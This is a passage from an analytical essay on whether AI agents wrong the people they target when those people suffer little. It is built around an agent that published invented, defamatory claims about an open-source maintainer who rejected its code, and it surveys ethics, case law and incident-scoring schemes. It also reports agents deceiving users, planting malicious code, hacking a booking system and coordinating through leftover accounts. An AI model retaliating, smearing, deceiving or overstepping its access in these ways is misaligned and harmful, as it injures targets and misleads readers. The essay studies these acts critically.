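The evidence that harassment affects people unevenly is stronger. Pew surveyed 10,093 American adults in September 2020 and found that 41% had experienced some form of online harassment. Among those who had, 34% of women and 14% of men said their most recent incident was very or extremely upsetting. About half of lesbian, gay and bisexual adults had faced one of the more severe forms, such as stalking or physical threats, compared with 23% of straight adults.

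Florence Enock and colleagues reported in 2024 that men and women in a nationally representative survey of 1,992 British adults saw harmful material online about equally often. The women were more afraid of becoming targets, though, and reported worse psychological effects from some experiences. Only 23% of the women were comfortable expressing political views online, against 40% of the men. The survey can't establish that fear of attack explains the whole gap.

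A damaged reputation can also harm some people more than others, however they feel about it. In a field experiment in Milwaukee published in 2003, the sociologist Devah Pager sent young men, some presenting a criminal record, to apply for 350 entry-level jobs. The record cut the callback rate from 34% to 17% for white applicants and from 14% to 5% for black applicants. Employers treat a conviction differently from a hostile blog post, so this is only indirect evidence about smears. But it does show that the same damage to reputation can leave one applicant with a reasonable chance of a callback and another with little.

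Shambaugh's line about the next thousand people is therefore partly an observation and partly a forecast. He can support the claim that he was unusually well prepared, and the surveys support the claim that many others would suffer more. But he is forecasting when he says that those others will be attacked, and when he warns that one person with a hundred agents could reach thousands of victims, whereas one malicious person could previously ruin only a few lives at a time.

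No well-documented case from 2026 seems to involve an agent badly hurting the person it targeted. In *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, Bonk (2026) describes an agent that is said to have removed someone from a waiting list, a much smaller loss that most people would find irritating.

But the lack of known serious cases is weak evidence that none exist. On 14 November, Matias (2026), one of the researchers who had criticised the Zurich experiment on Reddit, was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents harassing or intimidating people. He expected both deliberate and unintended harassment to become more common. People who are badly hurt may be less willing to write publicly about it than Shambaugh, who published four articles, and someone who receives a threat may not know that an agent wrote it.

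### Cornell on wrongs that reach a second person

So far this shows only that third parties can be harmed, and people are often harmed without being wronged. But some third parties clearly have complaints of their own. A writer who presents invented details as fact deceives readers, so those who believed MJ Rathbun's inventions have a complaint that doesn't depend on Shambaugh's. Ars Technica's editor seems to have agreed about his own readers, since he apologised to them separately. Anyone who installed malicious software would likewise have a complaint about what it did to their own computer.

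Relatives are a harder case. Suppose a driver looking at his phone kills a boy. The driver violated the boy's right not to be killed, and the boy's mother also seems to have a grievance. She may resent what the driver did to her, expect him to apologise and decide whether to forgive him for her loss. A stranger who reads about the crash can be angry at the driver, but it would be odd for the stranger to forgive him.

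The legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell argues from cases like this, in *Wrongs, Rights, and Third Parties* (2015), that violating one person's right can wrong somebody else. He later developed the view in a book, *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart* (2025). Lies can follow the same pattern. Suppose a man lies to a colleague that a poisonous mushroom is safe, and a stranger who overhears him picks some and falls ill. The stranger has a complaint against the man, even though the man was speaking only to his colleague. Broken promises can also follow this pattern. In an example from H. L. A. Hart, a man promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother. If he breaks the promise, the mother goes without care, even though the right to hold him to it belongs to the friend.

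Cornell explains these cases by giving rights and wrongs different roles. Rights guide people before they act, by settling what others can demand of them. Being wronged matters afterwards, when people work out who may complain and who should receive an apology. On the usual definition, a person is wronged only when somebody violates a duty owed to that person. Cornell thinks the complaint can belong to someone who was not owed the duty.

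One objection is that the mother had her own right that nobody wrongfully kill her son. Cornell's defenders can reply that this right would not restrict anyone in advance. If her son were an adult and agreed to go on a dangerous climb, his climbing partner wouldn't need her permission too. Her right would apply only once someone had violated his, which suggests that it just restates her complaint. This reply is good but not decisive, because a conditional right is still a right. Both sides agree that the driver wronged her.

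A more sceptical critic says that the driver harmed the mother but didn't wrong her. On this view, her anger on her son's behalf is justified and her grief is real, but her grief doesn't prove a separate wrong, just as a nearby café's loss of trade after the crash doesn't prove one. This explains the café's case well, but not why the driver should face the mother and apologise to her when he owes the café's owner neither.

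The most serious problem for Cornell is where to stop counting people as wronged. In the New York case about the railway passenger and his explosives, Judge Benjamin Cardozo held in 1928 that the injured woman couldn't rely on a breach of duty to somebody else. If she could, almost anyone a wrong eventually affected might have a complaint. Edwards, for example, wouldn't have written the article that cost him his job if MJ Rathbun had never attacked Shambaugh. But few people would say that the agent's operator wronged Edwards, who has accepted that the mistake was his own.

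A plausible limit is that the third party's loss must be of a kind that helps explain why the violated right matters. People want protection from false accusations partly because an accusation can turn employers and friends against them, and the people who share their lives then suffer too. The limit would include a partner who loses a home because Shambaugh lost a job over the smear, but not a journalist who misuses a chatbot while reporting on it. Some cases will be borderline, but the limit excludes the most absurd results.

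Cornell's view is particularly relevant when the target is unharmed, because the right and the loss then belong to different people. Shambaugh had a right against the publication of false details about him, but he might never lose anything by its violation. His partner might lose a great deal even though the agent violated none of the partner's own rights. If a complaint requires the same person to have both the right and the loss, neither of them has a complaint. If Cornell is right, the partner has one, however good-humoured Shambaugh is about what happened.

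This derived complaint depends on the target having been entitled to better treatment. If Shambaugh had agreed in advance to let an agent invent stories about him as a joke, the agent would not have violated his rights, and his partner would have no such complaint. Readers who believed the stories could still object.

### What witnesses lose

A volunteer who decides not to become a maintainer after reading about the attack on Shambaugh has lost something she wanted. Whether anyone wronged her depends partly on whether the attack was also directed at her. A gang that breaks one shopkeeper's windows so that the whole street will pay is threatening everyone on the street. MJ Rathbun did urge readers not to let people like Shambaugh decide who may contribute, but it evidently wrote the post to get one decision reversed. The volunteer drew her own conclusion from the post, and it is hard to see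 her as someone the agent threatened.

Waldron's account of dignity, which concerns people's standing as equals, suggests another way to describe her loss. He thinks of the assurance that others will treat one decently as a public good. Like clean air, it depends on the ordinary conduct of a great many people, and those who enjoy it rarely notice it. He compares hate speech to pollution, since one car's exhaust does no measurable harm but the exhaust of millions of cars does. Many attacks may therefore do harm together even if no single one has a detectable effect on its target or anyone else.

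Waldron was writing about vulnerable minorities, and his argument has to be stretched somewhat to cover software volunteers. Their loss is more limited. At the moment, a maintainer can reject a stranger's code without expecting him to search through her past in response. Shambaugh made a similar but broader claim, that hiring, journalism and the law all assume that a reputation is hard to destroy and that people can trace an action to whoever did it.

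One experiment supports the idea that visible assurance affects who takes part. J. Nathan Matias randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions on Reddit's science forum would open with an announcement of the community's rules, which included a ban on abuse. He reported in 2019 that the announcements raised newcomers' participation by 70% on average and made newcomers more than eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules. Reassurance is only one possible reason for the rise, since the announcements may also have helped in other ways, such as by explaining what kind of comment to write.

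Critics of Waldron, including the philosopher Robert Simpson, have questioned whether hateful speech damages people's standing in the way Waldron claims. The effect of attacks by AI agents is even less certain, because there have been so few. Sympathy for Shambaugh may have reassured other maintainers that the community would defend them.

Even if such attacks wear down assurance, that doesn't give everyone who relies on it a personal grievance. A man who dumps a bag of rubbish in a large park wrongs the public, but a visitor who never goes near that corner can hardly demand a personal apology. The loss of a public good is a reason for a community to make and enforce rules. Grok's antisemitic posts are different because they were about Jewish people as such. A Jewish reader who never interacted with Grok was still one of the people the posts were about, so she has a stronger claim to have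 been wronged herself.

### Complaints from the next target

Suppose Priya maintains a small software library alone. Three months after the attack on Shambaugh, a different operator's agent publishes a similar post about her. She can't sleep, her employer asks awkward questions, and she gives up the project. She clearly has a complaint about the attack on her, but it is less clear that she has one about the attack on Shambaugh.

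If the two attacks are unrelated, the later victim has no complaint about the earlier attack. A woman whose house is burgled in May can't complain that someone burgled a stranger in February, even though the February burglary showed that such things happen.

The second operator might instead have read about Shambaugh and copied the idea. That operator would then have wronged Priya. The February attack would be one cause of her trouble, but that isn't enough to make it a wrong against her. Shambaugh's own articles spread the news of what agents could do far more widely than MJ Rathbun's blog did, and he didn't wrong Priya by publishing them.

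The case changes if the later act made use of the earlier one. AISI found that one of its agents had left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and reports that later agents discovered and reused the accounts and materials the first agent had left behind. If one of those later agents had deceived someone using an account the first agent created, the victim could fairly complain about the creation of the account, because it was one of the steps that led to the deception.

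The same operator might also be behind both attacks. MJ Rathbun kept submitting code to other projects after it attacked Shambaugh. If it had smeared Priya on the fourth day, she could have said that its operator already knew what it could do and left it running anyway. Her complaint would be about the operator's carelessness towards her. The attack on Shambaugh would be her best evidence, but it would still be up to Shambaugh whether to pursue the wrong done to him.

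Priya might have had a complaint before either attack. Anyone who releases a combative agent among volunteers without reading what it publishes endangers every maintainer it is likely to deal with. If imposing such a risk can wrong people, whoever released this agent wronged Priya from the day it started, although it happened to attack Shambaugh first.

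## What does the law give a target who suffered no distress?

If Priya sued the operator whose agent smeared her, her lawyer would have to choose a type of claim. The choice might not matter much for her, because she lost sleep and gave up her project. But it could decide the case for someone as calm as Shambaugh, because only some claims can succeed without proof of distress or loss.

### Battery, trespass and severe distress

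A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. Battery, the tort of touching someone without consent, covers offensive contact as well as contact that injures. In American law, a man who kisses a sleeping stranger commits battery even though she felt nothing at the time. Trespass to land doesn't even require offence, so the napper in Ripstein's example would lose in court despite taking care to leave no trace.

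A claimant who proves one of these torts but no loss gets nominal damages, a token sum that recognizes that a right was violated. In *Ashby v White* (1703), officials stopped a man from voting, but his candidates won anyway. Chief Justice Holt thought the man had still suffered an injury, and the House of Lords agreed.

A person awarded only a token sum can also receive much larger punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer instead of compensating the victim. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a couple in Wisconsin refused to let a company haul a mobile home across their snow-covered field. The company did it anyway, without damaging the field. A jury awarded the couple $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages. The state's supreme court upheld both awards, partly because having to pay $1 would not deter anyone.

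AI agents rarely touch people or enter their land. The nearest equivalent is trespass to someone's belongings, such as a computer, for which American courts usually do require damage. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 of Intel's staff. California's supreme court ruled against Intel by four votes to three, because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor slowed them down. By that reasoning, Rob Pike couldn't have won such a case over AI Village's thank-you note either.

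A target who suffered no distress cannot win a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, though that tort looks better suited to an agent that bullies people. The claimant must show that the defendant's conduct was outrageous and that it caused severe distress. In *Harris v. Jones* (1977), a supervisor at a General Motors plant mimicked a worker's stammer more than thirty times over five months. The jury awarded damages, but Maryland's highest court held that the worker's humiliation, though real, was not severe enough. Shambaugh would also be unable to show severe distress, whatever the agent had written about him.

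The rule is defensible because insults are common, people can exaggerate their feelings, and courts don't want to punish every cruel remark. But it means that someone who torments a hardy person may owe nothing for conduct that would have made him liable for heavy damages if his victim had broken down.

### The eggshell skull and the thick skin

For battery, contact is offensive if it would offend a reasonable sense of personal dignity, regardless of how the claimant reacted. A man who laughs when a stranger spits in his face therefore has a claim, provided he didn't consent beforehand. Being horrified by an ordinary tap on the shoulder normally isn't enough for a claim.

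The victim's own constitution affects how much compensation a court awards. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), an eleven-year-old boy lightly kicked a classmate on the shin. The classmate had already injured that leg, and he lost the use of it. Wisconsin's supreme court said that a wrongdoer is liable for all the injury his act directly causes, even if he couldn't have foreseen it. Lawyers call this the eggshell-skull rule because it applies even to a victim whose skull is as thin as an eggshell.

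The principle that wrongdoers take their victims as they find them also applies to unusually hardy victims, although the law has no separate name for this case. Someone who batters a tough victim owes less compensation because the injury is small, but has still committed battery. In philosophy, Frick similarly separates how badly someone behaved from what happened to the victim.

The law is less generous to unusually fragile people when the injury is psychological than when it is physical. When carelessness has caused a psychological injury, English courts generally ask first whether a person of ordinary fortitude might have suffered some psychiatric injury in the circumstances. An unusually fragile claimant recovers in full only if the answer is yes. And because the tort in *Harris* requires severe distress, someone too tough to suffer it has no claim under that tort.

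Punitive damages are the main way to stop wrongdoers from benefiting from a victim's toughness, because they depend largely on the defendant's conduct. But English courts award them in only a few kinds of case.

### Errors nobody read and data nobody misused

A target who doesn't know about an act can't be distressed by it. The outcomes of several large cases about personal data have depended on whether such targets suffered anything they could sue for.

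In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that only people who have suffered concrete harm may sue in federal court. A credit agency had marked people's files as a "potential match" for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and a jury had awarded a class of 8,185 people more than $60 million. The Court held that 1,853 of them could sue because the agency had sent their misleading reports to businesses, but that the other 6,332 could not, although their files contained the same kind of error. Justice Kavanaugh compared the unsent files to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer, writing that a letter "that is not sent does not harm anyone" (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing*).

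The unsent letter is like the sneer at a neighbour's photograph in an empty room. But an injury can be concrete without being felt. The majority accepted damage to reputation and intrusion on privacy as concrete injuries, and the 1,853 did not each have to show that a business had turned them away or that they had lost sleep. On the same reasoning, the slander at the dinner party injured Ana as soon as the guests heard it. Shambaugh would also meet this requirement, because the agent published its post.

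The vote was five to four. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Thomas argued in dissent that courts had historically treated the violation of a private right as an injury in itself. His position is close to that of philosophers who think a person can be wronged without being harmed. The majority's rule binds only federal courts, so a state may let an unharmed person sue in its own courts.

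The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whom Google had secretly tracked to sell advertising. He suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total, for loss of control over their data, but offered no evidence of how any individual had been affected. The court unanimously held that the Data Protection Act 1998 gave compensation only for financial loss or distress, and that losing control of data was neither.

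Two years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted the newer General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies, and one man claimed €1,000 because the guess about him had upset him and made him feel exposed. Nobody outside the postal service had seen it. The court explains in *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023) that a claimant must prove an infringement, damage and a causal link between them, but the damage need not be serious. A man who was mildly upset might therefore get something, while a neighbour who was profiled in the same way but didn't care would probably get nothing.

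Whether a target who suffered no distress has a claim depends on what counts as damage. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a case about leaked Facebook users' data that losing control of the data could itself be damage, even if nobody had misused it and the user had no particular fears. The judges suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. The ruling is almost the reverse of *Lloyd*. It gives an undistressed person a claim by treating control as worth having, much as interest theorists do with the napper.

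British law is also changing. The UK Supreme Court's *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited* summarises the leading case, in which a pension administrator posted the benefit statements of 432 current and former police officers to out-of-date addresses. Only fourteen had an arguable case that someone had opened the envelope and read the statement, and the High Court threw out the rest. The Court of Appeal's *Farley v Paymaster* (2025) reversed that decision. Curtain and Foster (2025), in *Court of Appeal confirms no de minimis principle applies in data protection*, explain that the judges rejected any minimum level of harm and set aside remarks to the contrary in *Lloyd*, which concerned the older Act. The law firm Freshfields adds that distress is not essential, but a claimant who relies on fear of what might happen must show the fear was well-founded.

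The administrator appealed, and the UK Supreme Court heard the case in October 2026. The dispute is over how little damage is enough for a claim, so even if the officers win, a person who neither feared nor lost anything may still have no damage to claim for.

### When a chatbot accuses someone

Defamation law protects reputation, so it can help a person who feels no distress. Courts traditionally presumed that written defamation had done damage, and presumed the same of some spoken accusations, such as that someone had committed a serious crime. Since 2013, however, claimants in England and Wales have had to show that a statement caused serious harm to their reputation or was likely to. In the United States, when the subject is of public concern, a court can now presume damage only if the defendant acted with "actual malice", meaning that he knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded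 whether it was true.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel case decided in Georgia in May 2025, involved almost no damage. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that the chatbot summarised the complaint correctly when he pasted in parts of it. When he supplied a link instead, it replied that it couldn't open the page. He kept asking, and it eventually invented a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was false.

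The court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds:

- **Meaning:** a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT invents things, would not have taken the output as fact.
- **Fault:** Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, let alone malicious. Knowing that a model makes mistakes is not negligence in itself, or nobody could offer one.
- **Damages:** Walters admitted under questioning that the output had not damaged him, and this admission defeated any presumption that it had.

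Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought Walters should have dropped the case as soon as he made that admission. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects Walters would also have struggled in England, where it is hard to show serious harm when the only reader didn't believe the statement.

The decision is a weak precedent for an operator whose agent smears someone in public. The text about Walters had one reader, Riehl, who was sceptical and had asked for it himself. MJ Rathbun published its post on the open internet, and some readers took its side. Walters also admitted much more than Shambaugh did. His "I was not damaged" covers his reputation as well as his feelings, while Shambaugh's "I can handle a blog post" is only about how he feels.

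In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court took a different approach and refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products generated 22 false and damaging claims about him, including that he had committed sexual assaults and had a criminal record. Adams held that Delaware law doesn't require proof that anyone believed a defamatory statement, and that *Walters* was of little help because the Georgia court had ruled after hearing evidence. At this early stage, she had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true. One was that Google's chatbot had produced output admitting that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust the chatbot only on this point.

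Starbuck's distress helped his claim. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, should apply, and that it doesn't presume damage. Adams replied that emotional distress is enough to show damage in Tennessee, and that Starbuck had described his fear of an attack on his family. Since his claim survived under both Tennessee and Delaware law, she didn't have to decide which applied. A plaintiff who felt no distress would have had to rely on harm to his reputation under Tennessee law, or on Delaware's presumption of damage.

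The victims in a Munich case were companies, so they couldn't have felt distress. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google's AI summaries, which appear above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. On 28 May 2026, a regional court issued a temporary injunction against most of the claims. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they contained accusations that none of the linked pages made. It rejected the argument that users could check for themselves. It also gave an AI's opinions less protection than a person's, because an AI's opinions don't express anyone's conviction.

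*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under different statutes, and that the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. The Munich ruling isn't final either. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

### Suing an agent's operator

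All these defendants are companies whose chatbots answered users' questions. No court seems to have ruled yet on a smear that an AI agent published on its own initiative. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) described a hypothetical case in which a personal assistant overhears its owner complaining about a coworker and attacks the coworker on Twitter with damaging lies. The coworker might sue the owner, who might blame the manufacturer. The essay suggested borrowing from the rules that make employers liable for their staff, or requiring owners to buy insurance before letting an agent speak in public.

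The recent rulings suggest that the operator would be liable in a case like Shambaugh's. The Munich court held Google liable because Google controlled the system that produced the statements. MJ Rathbun's operator didn't train the models but did control the agent's accounts and blog. The Georgia court measured negligence by what a reasonable publisher would do, and a reasonable publisher would read an attack on a named person before publishing it.

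An older case, *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), is relevant to the six days after the post went up. Someone wrote on the wall of a men's toilet in a California bar that a woman was promiscuous. Her husband phoned to demand that the bar remove the words, and the bartender said he would do it when he got around to it. An appeal court held that a jury could treat the bar's owners as publishers of the words because they had knowingly left them up. An operator who knows what his agent has posted and leaves it online is in a similar position, at least if he knows or should know that it is false.

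Shambaugh would still have to find somebody to sue. GitHub would probably not have to pay, because federal law shields websites from liability for most of what other people post. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's supreme court held that a person who wants to unmask an anonymous online critic must first produce solid evidence of defamation. That rule protects honest critics, but it is hard to meet for a target who, like Shambaugh, doubts that the post was libellous. If he won, he might get little money.

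The agent can't be sued because it isn't a legal person, though that might change in some form. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Delaware officials had just announced a plan to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Such a firm could be sued.

### Retraction, removal and disclosure

A target who isn't distressed may not want money. Shambaugh asked for the agent to stop and for a public record of what it had done.

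American law often treats retraction as a step towards winning damages. Walters couldn't have won punitive damages in Georgia because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. In Delaware, Adams noted that a refusal to retract can be evidence of malice. But for someone whose only injury is to his reputation, a retraction may repair more of the harm than money would, if the people who saw the accusation also see the correction. MJ Rathbun published its apology as a separate post, so a reader who followed a link to the attack could easily miss it.

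Removal is a more thorough remedy. English judges who have found a statement defamatory can order a website's operator to take it down. American judges are warier of restricting speech, but California's supreme court held in 2007 that courts may forbid a defendant to repeat statements found defamatory at trial. The Munich injunction was also meant to prevent repetition. Google was no longer showing the offending texts, but it hadn't made a binding promise not to show them again, and nothing prevented its system from regenerating them. The same risk exists with any agent that keeps running after its operator has deleted one post.

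People can't use any of these remedies if they don't know they were targets. AISI's notices to the users its agent had dealt with therefore matter, even though the investigation found no harm. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about a data breach that is likely to put them at high risk, but there is no comparable general duty to tell someone that an AI agent has lied to them.

Telling people they dealt with an agent can upset them, as it did Demir, who was shocked to learn that he had been arguing with software. It may be reasonable for an operator to spare a contented person that upset if the agent only sent a dull email that had no effect. But kindness is a poor excuse for concealing a deception, because it lets the person who committed the wrong decide that the victim doesn't need to know. A useful notice would identify the operator and the messages the agent sent, so that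 recipients could reconsider anything they had done because of those messages.

### What an apology from an agent can accomplish

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology that MJ Rathbun's operator gave Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The condition is a mistake because, taken literally, it means that a target who copes well gets no apology. The operator could have said that the agent had published invented details about Shambaugh, that it was wrong to leave them online, and that the post was now gone. Shambaugh could have accepted that without having to show that he had suffered.

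Anonymity weakened the apology further. Someone who apologises under his own name risks some embarrassment and gives the other person a chance to answer him. The operator risked very little. He or she may have had a legal reason for caution, since an admission of fault can become evidence in court. Some laws reduce that danger, as in England, where an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence.

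Courts disagree about whether an insincere apology has any value. Japan's supreme court ruled in 1956 that a judge could order a defendant to publish an apology for defamation. South Korea's constitutional court held in 1991 that such orders violate freedom of conscience. The public can still learn from a forced apology that the accusation was false and that the victim was entitled to better treatment, even if everyone knows the defendant is still angry.

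Readers can learn from an agent's apology, too, that the attack was unjustified, even if they don't believe the agent feels remorse. If the apology accurately describes what the agent did, it may also help the target or an investigator. But if the agent is not a moral agent, it can't accept blame. MJ Rathbun couldn't reliably promise to behave better either, because it lacked the continuity to keep a promise. A change to its personality file, or a block on publishing without approval, would have been better evidence that the attack wouldn't happen again.

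An agent's apology works best as a correction, and MJ Rathbun's was a poor correction because the attack stayed online. Shambaugh took this as a sign that no human was paying attention. The agent had been posting to the blog by itself, so it could presumably have taken the attack down by itself, which would have helped Shambaugh more than the apology did.

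## How should the act be scored when its target is fine?

A court hearing Shambaugh's claim would look at one man's losses. People who keep incident databases, train safety filters or decide which fault to fix first have to compare thousands of acts, so they need a way to score them. If they score each act by how its target fared, the attack on Shambaugh looks minor.

### What existing schemes would record

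The AI Incident Database records the matplotlib case as *Incident 1373*. It lists Shambaugh among the people allegedly harmed, despite his calm, along with open-source maintainers, "supply-chain gatekeepers", matplotlib users and GitHub users. But the list doesn't show how much anyone lost, so a matplotlib user who never heard of the affair counts the same as Shambaugh, whom the post was about.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) takes a stricter approach. It collects 9,001 incidents from three public databases and compares 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told investors. Language models coded the incidents under written rules, identifying the type of subject "most directly harmed" or entering "no harm" if the material showed nobody harmed. Harm that people only feared didn't count.

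Under these rules, the coder would probably record Shambaugh as an individual who suffered reputational harm, because some readers sided with the agent. A cautious coder might record "no harm", since much of what Shambaugh wrote was about what could happen later. Either way, the record would leave out the other maintainers and the misled readers, because the coder records only one type of subject.

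The same rules count even very mild distress as harm. In one incident, Snapchat's chatbot posted an unintelligible image that some users mistook for a photo of their own wall or ceiling. The coder recorded psychological harm because some of them found it disconcerting. An attack on a man who felt no distress would get no such entry, even though this was only a software glitch. In another incident, researchers found that speech recognition systems made nearly twice as many errors for black speakers as for white ones. The coder entered this under human or fundamental rights, with no evidence that any speaker was upset. That category can therefore include a wrong that nobody felt, but the only examples in the rules are privacy, discrimination and surveillance, not lies or smears.

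Allmendinger and colleagues took their harm types from the OECD. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident for the OECD as an event that leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. They count psychological harm as injury to health and reputational damage as a breach of fundamental rights, so the attack on Shambaugh could be an incident even though he felt fine. They class near misses as hazards, so the malicious code in the AISI case would be a hazard unless the agent's lies had already violated somebody's rights. They also allow a series of small incidents to add up to a serious one, which would matter if agents smeared hundreds of people but harmed each of them only slightly.

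The OECD also has a reporting form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Anyone who fills it in must choose a level of severity and one or more types of harm. A separate, optional box covers effects on human rights. That box comes close to an entry for wrongs, but an ordinary lie to a stranger wrongs him without obviously violating his human rights. The severity field in the OECD's own incident monitor mostly concerns physical harm, and its scale, which includes hazard, injury and death, has no natural place for a smear.

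Perset and Aranda reproduce the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", in the version that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The item on rights requires neither distress nor any particular level of severity, so an act could qualify even if its target was calm. The matplotlib case would probably still go unreported, because the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of high-risk systems, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, and an agent that fixes bugs in charting software doesn't appear to be a high-risk system.

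*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a safety filter that reads the full record of what an agent did and labels the source of the danger, how the agent failed and the resulting harm. One of its ten categories of harm, psychological and emotional harm, includes content "attacking a person's dignity, causing distress, fear, anxiety, or trauma". On the natural reading, an attack on dignity belongs there because of how it makes someone feel, so the attack on Shambaugh would not qualify, though damage to reputation has its own category.

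*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), an update designed partly for OpenClaw agents, keeps both definitions and allows exactly one harm label per case. The attack on Shambaugh would have to be labelled either psychological or reputational harm, and a labeller who knew his reaction would presumably choose reputational. The record would then omit the insult. However, one of the prompts for the newer model concerns the harm that "could result", so an act need not be judged safe just because its target is calm. The update also adds a category for breaches of approval and audit rules "even when the immediate operational action appears bounded", so it can record a broken rule separately from any damage. But these rules mainly protect organisations rather than set out duties that an operator owes to strangers.

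Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, list at least 66 kinds of harm, including "Defamation and Public Shaming". They say severity depends on how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The attack on Shambaugh would therefore score higher than a post that its operator deleted within the hour, regardless of how either target felt. To show that their categories matter morally, they rated each one under eleven ethical theories. Reputational and identity harm averaged 2.09 out of 3, which they call a strong consensus. They support this with a test of statistical significance, but because they chose the theories themselves, the test can't show what a wider range of theories would imply.

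All these schemes start from harm. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) object that research on AI often conflates harm and wrong, which they distinguish, following Feinberg. In their example of a wrong that need not be a harm, a hiring algorithm rejects a qualified woman because she belongs to a protected group, but she would have refused the offer anyway and happily takes a job elsewhere. In the matplotlib case, their distinction would class Shambaugh's lost hours and any damage to his reputation as harms, and the publication of invented details as a wrong. They don't propose a scale for either.

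### Four rules for scoring

The simplest rule is to count the harm that occurred. It suits a court setting compensation, because nobody needs compensation for a loss they didn't suffer. But as a measure of conduct, it gives an operator a better score if the target happens to be tough. The attempt to plant malicious code in the AISI case would be scored as almost harmless.

Another rule is to add up the possible harms to everyone the same conduct could have reached, with each harm multiplied by its probability. This total is the expected harm. Someone who believes that all wrongs involve harm can still adopt this rule.

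But expected harm can be tiny even when a wrong is clear. If a company secretly uses a chatbot to argue against its customers' opinions and barely changes those opinions, its act would score close to zero. A strict harm theorist will accept that score, but anyone who thinks the company wronged its customers by deceiving them will want a separate entry for wrongs. The entry would name the duty, who owed it and to whom, without converting the breach into units of harm. For Shambaugh, it might record that the operator had a duty to him to remove the invented details after learning of them, but left them up.

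The strictest rule forbids some wrongs no matter how much harm they would prevent. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). They apply whatever goal a person is pursuing, even if the goal is to reduce the total number of violations. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient for his organs, even to save five others. Diberardino and colleagues defend a similarly strict rule, arguing that nobody should create an AI system that they can reasonably expect to wrong people.

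### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent smears whoever rejects its code, and any of 1,000 people could have been the one to reject it. Of these, 900 would lose 1 unit of wellbeing each, roughly an irritating afternoon. Another 90 would lose 20 units each, through weeks of bad sleep and awkward questions at work. The remaining 10 would lose 500 units each, because the smear would lead to a lost job or a breakdown.

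If the agent attacked all 1,000 people, they would lose 900 + 1,800 + 5,000 = 7,700 units, so the expected loss from attacking one of them at random is 7.7. If it attacks one of the 900 who would lose 1 unit each, scoring the act by her loss understates the expected loss nearly eightfold. A random attack would hit one of these 900 nine times in ten. The 10 people who would suffer most are 1% of the group but account for about 65% of the total loss.

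Collecting more cases may not reveal the worst harm. If agents attacked fifty people chosen at random from a large population with the same proportions, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the fifty belonged to the worst-hit 1%. A safety team could then measure every loss correctly and still not learn that the smear sometimes ruins people.

The act can also harm third parties. Suppose 300 readers believe the false details and lose 0.01 units each, or 3 units in total. There is also a 1% chance that a witness gives up a project she valued, a harm of 200 units, which adds 2 units of expected harm. With the target's 7.7 units, the expected total is 7.7 + 3 + 2 = 12.7. If the target is hardy and no witness gives anything up, the actual harm is 4 units, 1 to the target and 3 to the readers.

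The comparison case is a careless but respectful error. Another agent offers a maintainer a fix, says it is an AI agent and describes its tests honestly. Its operator forgot to check one setting, and the fix wipes the maintainer's test data. She loses a weekend, worth 10 units, as any other maintainer would have. The operator apologises and helps her restore the data. Nobody else loses anything.

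| Rule | Smear of a hardy target | Careless error | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that occurred | 4 | 10 | The error |
| Expected harm to the target | 7.7 | 10 | The error |
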